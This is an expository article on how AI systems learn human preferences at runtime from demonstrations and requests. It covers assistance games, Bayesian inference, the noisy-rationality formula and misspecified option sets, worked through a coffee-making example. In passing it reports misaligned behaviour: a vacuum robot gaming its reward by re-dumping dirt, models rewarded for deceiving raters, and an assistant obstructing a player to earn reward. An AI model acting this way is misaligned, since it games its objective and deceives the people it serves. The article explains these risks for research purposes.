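# Demonstrations and requests as ways to convey preferences to an AI system at runtime

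## What does it mean to convey preferences to a machine at runtime?

An AI system that works for a person needs information about what that person wants. Its designers can build in some of it beforehand, but the rest has to come from the person at runtime, the period after training when the system is working for her. She can demonstrate what she wants by acting while the system observes, or she can make a request. Researchers in AI and robotics treat both as communication, and one can compare them by what they reveal, how much effort they require from her and how they fail.

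Suppose Ruth wants coffee and has a new robot in her kitchen. She could make the coffee while the robot watches and let it infer what she wanted, or she could ask it to fetch her a cup. The robot learns something either way, but a good deal stays unsaid, including how strong she likes her coffee, that grinding beans at six would wake her son, and that she would rather go without than have the robot take the neighbour's milk. A robot that treated her request as everything she wants could do a lot of harm while getting the coffee.

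### The standard model and Russell's alternative

For most of its history, AI has avoided this difficulty by assuming that people can give a machine its objectives in advance. The machine then counts as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this the standard model. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes how a route planner gets a destination and a measure of cost, a learning system gets a rule for scoring outcomes, and "the machine does the rest". Control theory, statistics and much of economics follow the same pattern. It works well for chess, where the rules define winning.

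Nobody can fit everything that matters into one performance measure. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook: if a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, indefinitely. In an interview with the Estonian public broadcaster's science site (ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*), Russell has since said that he overlooked this general problem when he framed the first edition in 1994 around agents that maximise such a measure.

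Russell's alternative rests on three principles, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible; the machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are; and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. The machine's uncertainty matters when it can still get more evidence. Say the robot thinks it 60 per cent likely that Ruth wants coffee and 40 per cent likely that she wants tea, and that the wrong drink is worth nothing to her. If the robot can never learn more, it should make coffee, just as it would if coffee were its fixed objective. But if Ruth is about to walk in and reach for a tin, the robot does better to wait. That is why Russell characterises the difference between the two models by the flow of preference information from humans to machines at "run-time".

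He counts many things as evidence of people's preferences: choices, inaction, commands, requests, guidance, permissions, artifacts and social structures. Ruth's coffee-making is evidence, as are her request for a cup, her walking past the herbal tea every morning for a year, and the mug she keeps beside the machine. A demonstration and a request are therefore evidence about the same unknown preferences, which makes it possible to compare them.

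### The basic terms

Ruth's *preferences* are her ranking of possible outcomes, including outcomes that nobody has mentioned. Russell calls them "preferences among lotteries over complete futures", where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. So her preferences also determine whether a near-certain hot coffee is worth a small chance of waking her son. A *reward function* represents preferences with numbers, such as ten points for hot coffee by seven and minus forty for a woken child. Ruth doesn't need to have these numbers in her head, as long as they reproduce her ranking of outcomes and her choices about risk.

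A *protocol* is a set of signals that a person can send, together with the rule the machine uses to interpret them. If Ruth holds up an empty cup, the machine might bring her a coffee under one rule and a clean cup under another. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) formalises this as a signalling game, in which a sender with private knowledge picks a message and a receiver acts on it. The human is the sender, the robot is the receiver, and the message is evidence of what the human prefers. The receiver in a signalling game may have interests of its own, but this robot aims to maximise the human's utility.

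Even when a person and a machine want the same outcome, they may not share a rule for interpreting the person's signals. *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy* (2022) considers a person who steers a robot arm with a joystick and wants it to pick up a notepad rather than a marker. She doesn't know which joystick movement would most efficiently indicate the notepad. The robot has a convention for interpreting her movements but doesn't know which object she wants.

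A *demonstration* is behaviour from which the machine infers what the person wants, such as Ruth making her own coffee. She may just want the coffee, or she may slow down and exaggerate her movements to teach the machine. In a *request*, the person asks the machine to do something or bring something about, as in "Could you get me a coffee?" An *instruction* is a request that names a specific action, such as "Press the button with the steam symbol." A *description* is a statement of how good or bad some feature of the world is, with no request for action, such as "Coffee from the place downstairs is worse than none." The robot can use that description tomorrow in a different shop, whereas the instruction about the button is of little use away from that coffee machine.

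In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the 2016 paper, contrasted coded signals with ordinary purposeful behaviour. A person could in principle encode her preferences in arbitrary symbols, even left and right turns in a maze, and convey an almost unlimited amount about them. But if the robot decodes the symbols with a slightly different key, there is no limit to the damage, and it might even end up minimising what she values. Ordinary purposeful behaviour carries less information but is much safer to interpret, since the robot need only assume that people tend to do what they want, with mistakes. English requests presumably fall in between, because a few words can single out one goal from a great many, but only if the listener shares the speaker's conventions.

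### The assistance game

The usual model for proving or refuting such claims is the *assistance game*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and Alan Fern and colleagues had published a similar model in 2014. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, an older technique, infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identified two problems with using it alone. First, a robot that infers from Ruth's mornings that coffee is rewarding, and adopts that reward as its own, will try to get coffee for itself rather than for Ruth. Second, the technique assumes that the person behaves as though nobody were watching, which rules out deliberate teaching, such as explaining or pointing things out.

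The game proceeds as follows.

1. There are two players, a human H and a robot R, in a shared world. Each has a set of available actions. Russell points out that the human's may include speech, so that reaching for a tin and asking for a coffee are both moves in the game.
2. There is one reward function, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). It gives a number for the state of the world s and the two players' actions, and the same number goes to both players. The parameter θ (theta) stands for what the human wants.
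3. Chance picks θ and the starting state from a probability distribution, the *prior*, which both players know. The human sees θ and the robot does not.
4. At each step both players observe the state and act, and each sees what the other did. In the turn-taking version that *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses, the robot sees the human's move before it chooses its own.
5. The robot revises its belief about θ in the light of the human's act, the world changes, and play continues.

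The best pair of strategies for the human and the robot is the one with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting a little less than earlier ones. Because they share this reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without either being told to.

The revision in the last step follows Bayes' rule. The robot holds a probability for each hypothesis about what Ruth wants, and after each thing she does it multiplies that probability by how likely the act would be if the hypothesis were true. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one. In symbols:

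new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × P(act | θ)

Suppose the robot starts with even odds that Ruth wants coffee or tea, and she then opens the left-hand cupboard. If she opens it eight times in ten when she wants coffee and twice in ten when she wants tea, the robot should now put the probability that she wants coffee at 80 per cent.

The machine's inference depends on the last factor, P(act | θ), which is its half of the protocol. To interpret Ruth's hand on the cupboard door, the robot needs an assumption about what she would have done had she wanted something else. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* makes the general point that how the robot's belief changes depends on the human's entire policy, not just on the act the robot saw. Two robots with the same prior and the same view of the kitchen can reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about Ruth.

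The 2016 paper gives an example with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is initially equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either fifty of each or ninety of one kind, and the game ends. Suppose the human makes two staples when θ is below one third, one of each in the middle third, and two paperclips above it. If the human makes two staples, θ must be below one third, with an average of one sixth, and the robot should act as if one sixth were the true value. Ninety staples are then worth 75 and fifty of each only 50, so it makes staples. If the human had made one of each, the average would have been one half, and fifty of each (worth 50) would have been better than ninety of either (worth 45). Acting on the average is right here because the robot gets no further signal,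 and in that situation Russell's model reduces to the standard one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that at least one optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's current belief. The robot therefore doesn't need to store the morning's events, only the probabilities it derived from them.

Real people fit the model imperfectly. Ruth may not know what she wants. In the Filan interview, Hadfield-Menell gives the example of someone from a society without tea or coffee, whose first choice shouldn't be taken as her preference because she hasn't yet tried both. Wants also change. He concedes that if θ stands for how a person feels from day to day, treating it as constant is wrong. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets θ differ from round to round, provided the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. A gap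 in the prior looks more serious than either problem. As Filan remarked, Bayesian inference recovers easily from a prior that is off by a factor of two, but not from one that leaves out the truth. If none of the hypotheses in the robot's prior involves a sleeping child, watching Ruth make coffee will never add one that does.

### Runtime communication and training on human feedback

Most AI assistants learn how to behave through another process, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's responses during training, and an algorithm adjusts the model towards responses that people rate highly. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with an assistance game, in which the human acts in the same world as the machine and has a goal there that the machine must find out. RLHF raters only score responses from outside the task.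 They can also be fooled, which rewards deception. Scoring one response at a time also gives the model little incentive to stay uncertain about a user's goal or to ask about it.

Training and communication at runtime can work together, as in an experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues. They built an assistant for the block-building game Minecraft that helps a player build a house without being told which of some 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans the player has in mind. Training gave the assistant a neural network that predicts human actions and rewards, which it used to interpret the player's actions and infer the plan at runtime. In one episode the assistant built the walls too high, the player broke a single block, and the assistant inferred the right height and removed the rest. With a simulated player on unfamiliar houses, the assistant cut the player's building actions from about 200 to 158, while the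 share of the house completed rose from 71 to 80 per cent. Human participants also needed significantly fewer actions with its help.

A deployed language model is in much the same position. The prompt is a request, worked examples pasted into the prompt are demonstrations, and "no, shorter than that" is a correction. Each changes what the model does next without needing to alter the network's internal settings, which were fixed in training. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) defines a "conversational assistance game" whose moves include requests, questions, answers and corrections. In its system, a language model writes out several guesses at what the user intends, scores each for its fit with the conversation so far, and revises the guesses and scores as messages arrive. On a benchmark of household tasks,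 this method satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the user's preferences with no additional training, against 44 per cent for a model trained with other researchers' method to ask clarifying questions. A language model simulated the users, so the figures show that the method can work but not how well it would serve Ruth.

An ordinary chatbot keeps no such explicit list of hypotheses. In a 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell argued that language models do not fit the standard model either, because their makers train them to imitate people, and a good imitator of goal-driven behaviour is likely to acquire the goals. It would then pursue them on its own account, like the robot that wants the coffee for itself. His argument rests on plausibility rather than measurement, and developers now add much more training meant to make models act in people's interests. But his concern is a reason to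 test whether any particular model treats Ruth's signals as the well-designed listener in the assistance game would.

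## How can a demonstration and a request be measured on one scale?

What the robot learns from Ruth depends on P(act | θ), the probability of her act given what she wants. We can guess at that probability when she puts a hand on a cupboard door, but it is harder to specify when she speaks, pushes the robot's arm or presses the off switch. Researchers had mostly worked out a separate method for each kind of act. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed one rule for all of them in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. The robot treats each act as a choice from a set of options, each of which stands for some behaviour by the robot. It assumes that the person tends to pick the option whose behaviour she would like best.

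Under this rule, a demonstration and a request each give the robot a probability to use in Bayes' rule, so we can measure how much each one reduced the robot's uncertainty.

### The formula

Let C be the set of options, and let r(c; θ) be the average reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, if θ is what the person wants. The probability that she chooses c is

P(c | θ) = exp(β · r(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′; θ))

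where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. A choice is more likely the better it is, and less likely the better the alternatives are. The formula expresses *noisy rationality*, the assumption that people choose better options more often, but not always.

The number β (beta) sets how reliably a person chooses the option they value most. Suppose Ruth can make one of three drinks, and her favourite is worth 2 to her and the others 0. At β = 0 she picks at random. She makes her favourite 38 per cent of the time at β = 0.1, 79 per cent at β = 1 and 99.5 per cent at β = 3.

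Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form with Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for a good enough option instead of searching for the best. Suppose the robot knows only that Ruth's choices fall short of the best by a certain amount on average. Among all the probability distributions that fit this fact, the exponential one has the highest entropy, so it adds no other assumption about her mistakes. A larger average shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. This is a reason to use the formula when the robot knows little about a person, but it isn't evidence that people err this way. For example, the formula makes two equally good options equally likely, even if one is hidden at the back of the cupboard.

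To use it, the robot needs an option set and a mapping from options to behaviour. Jeon and colleagues define both for four kinds of signal, as follows.

| What Ruth does | The options she had | The behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates, by guiding the robot's arm through a movement | Every path the arm could have taken | That same path |
| Instructs: "Avoid the rug" | Every instruction the robot can handle | Any path that fits the words, all equally likely |
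| Corrects, by pushing the arm while it moves | Every push she could have given at that moment | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new point |
| Switches the robot off | Pressing the switch or leaving it alone | Staying put for the rest of the task, or finishing the plan |

The mapping is necessary because a reward function scores what happens in the world. The robot cannot score the words "avoid the rug" until it has worked out which paths they allow. The last row also means the robot can learn when Ruth does nothing, since leaving the switch alone was one of her two options. Others have extended the list. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), for example, sets out options and mappings for six kinds of feedback, including numerical ratings and descriptions.

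### Three drinks

Suppose Ruth's favourite drink is instant coffee, espresso or tea, and the robot initially assigns each a probability of 1/3. Her favourite is worth 2, each of the others is worth 0, and β is 1.

First she demonstrates by making instant coffee when she could have made any of the three drinks. If instant coffee is her favourite, the probability that she makes it is e² / (e² + 1 + 1) = 7.39 / 9.39 = 0.79. If she prefers espresso or tea, she makes instant coffee by mistake, with probability 1 / 9.39 = 0.11 in each case. The robot considered the three tastes equally likely beforehand, and the three probabilities add up to one before rounding, so they are also its new beliefs about which drink she prefers.

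Now suppose that she makes a request instead, and can say only "coffee" or "tea". "Coffee" stands for instant coffee or espresso with equal probability. It is worth 1 on average to someone who prefers either kind, because half the time it brings the right drink, and nothing to a tea drinker. "Tea" is worth 2 to a tea drinker and nothing to the others. So a coffee drinker says "coffee" with probability e / (e + 1), or 0.73, and a tea drinker says it with probability 1 / (1 + e²), or 0.12. Dividing the probabilities for the three preferences by their sum, 1.58, gives beliefs of 0.46 for instant coffee, 0.46 for espresso and 0.08 for tea.

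The common scale is entropy, measured in bits. Entropy is the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign changed. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and three equally likely tastes have an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The demonstration lowers the entropy of the tastes to 0.96 bits, and the request lowers it to 1.31.

| Signal | Instant coffee | Espresso | Tea | Fall in uncertainty |
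|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | |
| Makes instant coffee | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.62 bits |
| Says "coffee" (could have said "tea") | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.27 bits |
| Says "instant coffee" (could have said "espresso" or "tea") | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.62 bits |

The demonstration removes more than twice as much uncertainty because it indicates which kind of coffee the person wants. The request is slightly better at excluding tea. A tea drinker is about as unlikely to say "coffee" as to make instant coffee by mistake, but both kinds of coffee drinker would readily say "coffee", so the request leaves two likely alternatives to tea instead of one.

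That small advantage can matter more than the total. If the instant coffee has run out and the robot can make only espresso or tea, the demonstration gives it no reason to prefer either, at 0.11 each, whereas the request favours espresso by 0.46 to 0.08. The number of bits measures how much a signal narrows down Ruth's tastes in general, but not how useful the signal is for a particular decision.

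In the last row of the table, Ruth has three phrases, one for each drink. The options and their rewards are then the same as in the demonstration, so the resulting beliefs are the same too. The demonstration had conveyed more than the request because Ruth had only two words for three drinks. Even if β were infinite and she never misspoke, "coffee" would leave the two kinds of coffee equally likely and remove only 0.58 bits of uncertainty, which is less than the noisy demonstration removes.

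How much a signal conveys therefore depends on what else the person could have done. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a small grid. If a person compares two paths that both end at the goal, the robot learns nothing about how much she values the goal. It does learn about this if she demonstrates a path to the goal, because she could have demonstrated one that ended somewhere else. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar result for a small test environment. With five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations narrowed down the reward function most. A demonstrated step has to beat every alternative, while the winner of a comparison has to beat only one. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it down most, since enough of them can rank paths that nobody would demonstrate.

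### When the robot is wrong about the options

People rarely list the options they considered, so the robot has to assume them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that it may assume the wrong ones. Say the espresso machine was broken when Ruth made instant coffee. Her only options were instant coffee and tea, and the right beliefs would be 0.59 for instant coffee, 0.33 for espresso and 0.08 for tea. A robot that doesn't know the machine was broken arrives at 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 as before, because it assumes she turned down espresso.

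Requests are open to the same error. A guest who doesn't realise that the robot understands "instant coffee" and "espresso" will just say "coffee". If the robot assumes she had all four phrases to choose from, "coffee" is a mediocre choice for any guest, so it looks more like a slip. The robot then assigns tea a probability of 0.18 instead of 0.08.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, fuller packet concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. They measured the effect of such errors using simulated people who demonstrated routes across grids containing lava, while the robot assumed they were choosing from a different set of routes. Most mistakes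 about the options did no harm, and the median loss of reward was zero for every type of mistake they tried.

One type did much worse, with a mean loss of 2.06 against 0.23 or less for each of the others, though a few very large losses account for much of that mean. In these cases, the robot's list included the best route, which the person could not take, and left out some routes that she could. The best route available to her could therefore be the worst of those the robot considered. If every alternative on the list is shorter and crosses less lava, the robot infers that she wants long walks through lava, when she wants the opposite. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming a large set of options.

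Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. In their example, a user steers a robot arm with a joystick to teach it to carry a cup of coffee, but even her best attempt spills most of it. If the robot assumes that she could have demonstrated any movement, it infers that she likes spilling. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, for a person who always picks her best option, overestimating what she can do may at worst teach the robot the wrong reward, while underestimating it may at worst teach the robot nothing. The robot cannot simply wait to see what she can do, because people who are trying to teach seldom show their bad options. If she can either tilt the cup or turn it upside down, and β is 5, the chance that she turns it upside down at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29 per cent.

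The two recommendations are compatible, since both are meant to keep a person's best effort from ranking near the bottom of the robot's list. Adding worse options that the person avoided can prevent this, and so can removing better ones that the person couldn't manage. Jonnavittula and Losey in effect do both, because their algorithm compares each demonstration only with noisier and simpler versions of itself. They tested it with ten students whose controls made the desired movements impossible to demonstrate. It recovered what the students wanted more accurately than a method that assumed they could demonstrate anything. A drawback is that a robot that always assumes people meant to do better than they showed may "improve" something that a skilled person did on purpose.

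Even a complete list of options can mislead the robot if it counts near-identical options separately. Suppose it lists instant coffee twice, once in the blue mug and once in the white. The formula now makes someone who prefers instant coffee less likely to choose either mug, so the robot's belief after the demonstration that Ruth prefers instant coffee drops from 0.79 to 0.70, even though her tastes and actions haven't changed. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, showed that people don't behave as the formula predicts here. When the researchers offered one path to the left of an obstacle and one to the right, 47.5 per cent of participants went left. They gave another group two more paths on the right, nearly identical to the first one there. The formula predicted that only 23 per cent would now go left, but 41 per cent did. The researchers' own model, which discounts options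 that resemble one another, predicted 47.5 per cent.

Researchers disagree about which options the person is choosing from, even for something as simple as an emergency stop. Jeon and colleagues give the person two options, stopping the robot or leaving it alone. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, assume that the person sees the whole planned route and chooses where along it to stop the robot. If Ruth stops the robot at its fifth step, then under the two-option version the robot infers that she would rather it stopped there than went on. Under the other version it also infers that she approved of the first four steps, since she could have stopped it sooner. That second inference is wrong if she had only just started watching.

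A person who can both show and tell also has to choose how to communicate. Jeon and colleagues simulated someone who could either correct a robot or switch it off. When she chose between these methods with some care, a robot that took account of the one she didn't choose learned more than a robot that ignored it. When she chose at random, treating her choice as informative made the robot's decisions considerably worse.

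### When the robot is wrong about the mapping or β

The mapping for language depends on an assumption about how people use words. If "coffee" means instant coffee nine times in ten in Ruth's house, the robot's belief in instant coffee after her request should be 0.56, not 0.46. Treating the two kinds as equally likely also assumes that Ruth expects the robot to choose between them at random, when she may be relying on it to remember what happened yesterday. Demonstrations have a simple mapping only when the person physically moves the robot. If Ruth makes the coffee herself, the robot still has to decide which of its own actions would count as doing the same thing, and which of hers it should copy.

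β is harder to pin down because nobody can observe it directly. As *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) notes, choices depend only on β multiplied by the difference in reward. A favourite drink worth 2 at β = 1 produces exactly the same choices as one worth 20 at β = 0.1, so from choices alone the robot can't tell a person who cares a little and chooses carefully from one who cares a great deal and chooses carelessly.

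The comparison between showing and telling still depends on β. The drinks example used β = 1 throughout, but working an unfamiliar machine is harder than saying a word. If Ruth's β is 0.5 when she demonstrates and 1 when she speaks, making instant coffee yields beliefs of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21 and removes only 0.18 bits of uncertainty. The vague request "coffee" removes 0.27 bits, so it is now more informative than the demonstration.

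Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. For example, if Ruth's true β is 0.5 and the robot assumes 3, it becomes 99.5 per cent sure of instant coffee when it should be 58 per cent sure, and later evidence will hardly change its estimate. If her true β is 3 and the robot assumes 0.5, it is less sure than it should be but still makes the right drink.

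They also found that the most informative kind of signal depends on β. Demonstrations were most informative when simulated people chose reliably, and comparisons when they chose erratically. Someone who demonstrates almost at random has many options and often picks one the robot learns little from, but in a comparison the robot can pick two options that help it distinguish between its hypotheses.

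To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues asked people to act on reward functions that the researchers already knew. In simulations with five pieces of feedback for each of four such functions, using the estimated β worked nearly as well as using the true one. The estimate also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted, a systematic bias that the formula doesn't describe, but not when they were too optimistic about their chances. In a small study, seven participants gave demonstrations with awkward controls and answered easy comparisons. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons. The method also requires people to pretend to want something, which Ruth may not care to do.

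Current work has largely given up using one β for all feedback. *MAVRL* (2026) simulates people with separate β values for demonstrations and comparisons. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), argues that a single β per person, fixed across all contexts, is still too crude. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets β vary with the expected reliability of each piece of feedback.

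*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) explains why variation from one choice to the next causes problems. People may split evenly between two options because the options are equally good, or because an important difference is hard to notice. The standard analysis treats both cases as near-indifference. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but people notice B's advantage over C far more easily than A's advantage over C. A model with one fixed β can then rank B above A, even though most people prefer A when comparing the two directly. More data of the same kind won't fix this, because many combinations of reward, attention and habit produce identical choices. Other kinds of evidence might help, such as response times, which in a set of perceptual comparisons that Xing examined carried information about the size of the difference that single answers lacked.

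## What can a machine learn from a demonstration, and what does it get wrong?

When Ruth makes coffee, most of her actions have no value in themselves. She fills the kettle because she needs hot water for coffee, but a robot that scored each step separately might infer that she likes filling kettles. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that explains the whole sequence.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, use a Bayesian version that works as follows.

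1. The robot starts with a list of candidate reward functions and a prior probability for each.
2. For each candidate, it works out the value of every possible action in every situation, counting the rewards that the action leads to later.
3. It turns these values into probabilities with the noisy-rationality formula.
4. It multiplies together the probabilities of the steps the person took. The result is the probability of the whole demonstration under that candidate.
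5. It applies Bayes' rule.

Filling the kettle is about as likely for a tea drinker as for a coffee drinker, so it hardly changes the robot's beliefs, while spooning instant coffee into a mug changes them a lot.

Because the robot infers a reward function, it can do more than copy the human. In the office-supplies game described earlier, the human can make two items and the robot ninety. If she makes two staples, a robot that copied her would also make two, but one that infers how much she values staples can make far more.

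### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Behaviour rarely singles out one reward function. A reward function of all zeros fits any demonstration by a perfectly rational person, because every action is then optimal. Doubling every reward leaves the best plan unchanged.

Other explanations matter more in practice. Ruth may make coffee because she likes the taste, because she needs the caffeine, or because she values ten minutes alone in the kitchen before her son wakes. On an ordinary morning, she would make it the same way in all three cases. But if the robot tries to help by bringing her coffee in bed, it will satisfy the first two wants and frustrate the third.

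Early algorithms looked for reward functions consistent with the behaviour, usually found many, and picked one by a rule of thumb, often choosing the function under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. The Bayesian version keeps all the candidates and gives each a probability, which represents the robot's uncertainty. But if two candidates predict exactly the same behaviour, their relative odds stay as the prior set them, however many demonstrations the robot observes.

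Ruth's mistakes can help here. If she always made her favourite drink, the robot would learn that she likes instant coffee best, but not how she ranks the other two. Suppose instead that β is 1, instant coffee is worth 2 to her and tea is worth 0. If espresso is also worth 0, she will make it on about 11 mornings in 100, but if it is worth 1, she will make it on about 24. The robot can therefore learn how much she likes espresso from how often she makes it, provided that it knows β and her mistakes follow the formula.

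### Mistakes, missing abilities and missing situations

People often don't choose the action that best serves their preferences. Russell gives the example of a chess player who loses. A machine that assumed she always chose the best move would conclude that she wanted to lose. Noisy rationality, which assumes that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, only partly solves the problem. People still make blunders that can lose the game because they don't see the reply coming, so the machine needs to know how far ahead the player can think. Even then, if a player leaves her queen undefended against her son, she may have overlooked the threat or she may be letting him win.

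A robot can also infer the right reward function but use it wrongly, like the robot that wanted Ruth's coffee for itself. The assistance game avoids this by making Ruth's reward the robot's objective. In their Minecraft experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues tried to make a passive assistant do more by rewarding it only for its own building actions. They warn of a related danger, that the assistant might gain by preventing the player from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

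Ruth can't demonstrate some of the things she wants. If the roof leaks, she can put a bucket under the drip, but she can't mend the roof. A robot that copied her would fetch more buckets. A robot that inferred her reward function might realise that she wants a dry floor and mend the roof, as long as it knew that she couldn't do it herself. If it thought she could have mended the roof, it would infer that she prefers buckets, which is the same error about options as in the peanut example. Even a robot that interpreted the bucket correctly wouldn't learn from it how much she would pay for a repair or whether she minds scaffolding outside her window.

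A demonstration also leaves out situations that don't arise. Say the robot is unsure whether Ruth would object to its taking the neighbour's milk. As long as she has milk of her own, she behaves the same way whether she would object or not, so her behaviour is equally probable under both hypotheses and Bayes' rule leaves the odds unchanged. The better she runs her kitchen, the less often the robot will see what she does when something goes wrong. This is a serious limitation for a robot that will work unsupervised, because its own actions may create situations she would never have got into.

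### Demonstrating in order to teach

Ruth can fill some of these gaps if she knows the robot is learning from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach the robot. She would do better to show it where she keeps the spare coffee and what to do if someone leaves the pot on the heating plate too long.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that a human who acts as an expert working alone would can be informing a robot the wrong way, even when the robot expects her to act like that. The proof uses the game with paperclips (worth θ) and staples (worth 1 − θ), in which the human makes two items and the robot then makes ninety of one kind or fifty of each. The earlier example assumed the human's cut-offs of one third and two thirds, but the proof works out what she should do.

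Suppose she ignores the robot. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 2θ. So she makes two staples if θ is below one half, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only if it is exactly one half. A robot that expects this and sees two staples puts the average value of θ at one quarter. Ninety staples are then worth 67.5 and fifty of each only 50, so it makes ninety staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is one half and makes fifty of each.

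Now suppose that θ is 0.49, so that she very slightly prefers staples.

| Human makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | Ninety staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | Fifty of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In general, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51 whatever θ is. The two totals are equal when θ is 41/92, or about 0.446. The same comparison for two paperclips gives an upper limit of 51/92, or about 0.554. She should make one of each when θ is between these limits, which are the ones the paper reports. The robot has no reason to respond differently once she adopts this policy. Two staples now imply an average θ of about 0.22, so making ninety staples is still its best reply.

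The proof shows that expert behaviour can be suboptimal, but the loss in this game is small. θ falls between those limits only 11 per cent of the time, and teaching then gains an average of 2.5, so overall it adds about 0.27 to an average total of 69.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that teaching had a clear advantage over expert demonstration in a harder task. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to act alone from a random starting point. In one example, the expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. The teacher visited both rewarding areas, and the robot learned a much better map of the rewards. Over 500 random reward functions, robots that had learned from the teacher did better on every measure. They lost the least reward when their model of the human allowed for some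 mistakes but not too many. If the model assumes a perfect human, many different reward functions would produce the same path, so it is harder for the teacher to show the robot which one is right.

Ho and colleagues tested whether real people teach in this way. In their model, a teacher chooses a demonstration according to how strongly it would lead an observer to the right reward function:

P(demonstration | reward) ∝ P(reward | demonstration)^α

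The observer's belief on the right comes from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and a larger α means the teacher chooses the most informative demonstration more consistently. The paper illustrates this with sets of numbers. Drawing three even numbers at random with replacement is equally likely to produce {2, 2, 2} or {2, 18, 202}. A teacher would choose the second set, because a learner who saw the first might think "even" meant "the number 2".

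In the first experiment, 59 participants moved around a grid with three possible goals. The researchers told one group to reach a named goal and the other to show a partner which goal was the right one. Suppose the right goal was up and to the right, with another goal in the lower right corner. Someone who went right first would seem to be heading for the corner, so a teacher should go up first. The showing group took the more informative route an average of 1.82 times out of three trials for each goal where the route mattered, against 1.05 for the other group. The showing group also swerved more on the way to the corner goal, which the model hadn't predicted. Ho and colleagues suggest that these participants were trying to make their final approach more obvious.

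The second experiment was closer to teaching preferences. Each of three tile colours was either safe or worth minus two points, which gave eight possible reward functions. The 58 participants knew which colours were safe, and those in the showing group also earned the points that a learner would later win after watching them. The showing group took detours through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. Someone who only wanted to reach the goal would have no reason to do this. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that nobody is teaching, still recovered the rewards more accurately from these demonstrations than from ordinary ones. Participants had a single small grid and were told exactly what each colour was worth, so the results show that people can teach by example,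 but not that they could teach all their household preferences that way.

In later work, Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe a communicative demonstration as an ordinary act with an added layer of meaning. A pause or a repetition can carry that meaning, but only if both parties understand that the demonstrator intends to convey something. If Ruth wipes the counter twice to show that hygiene matters, a robot that doesn't know she is teaching may think she missed a spot.

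### Should the robot assume that she is teaching?

A robot that expects to be taught can draw stronger conclusions. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) bases a solution to the assistance game on this idea, using established psychological models of how people make decisions and reason about other minds. The human acts *pedagogically*, meaning she considers what the robot will learn from her. The robot interprets her actions *pragmatically*, taking into account that she chose them partly to inform it.

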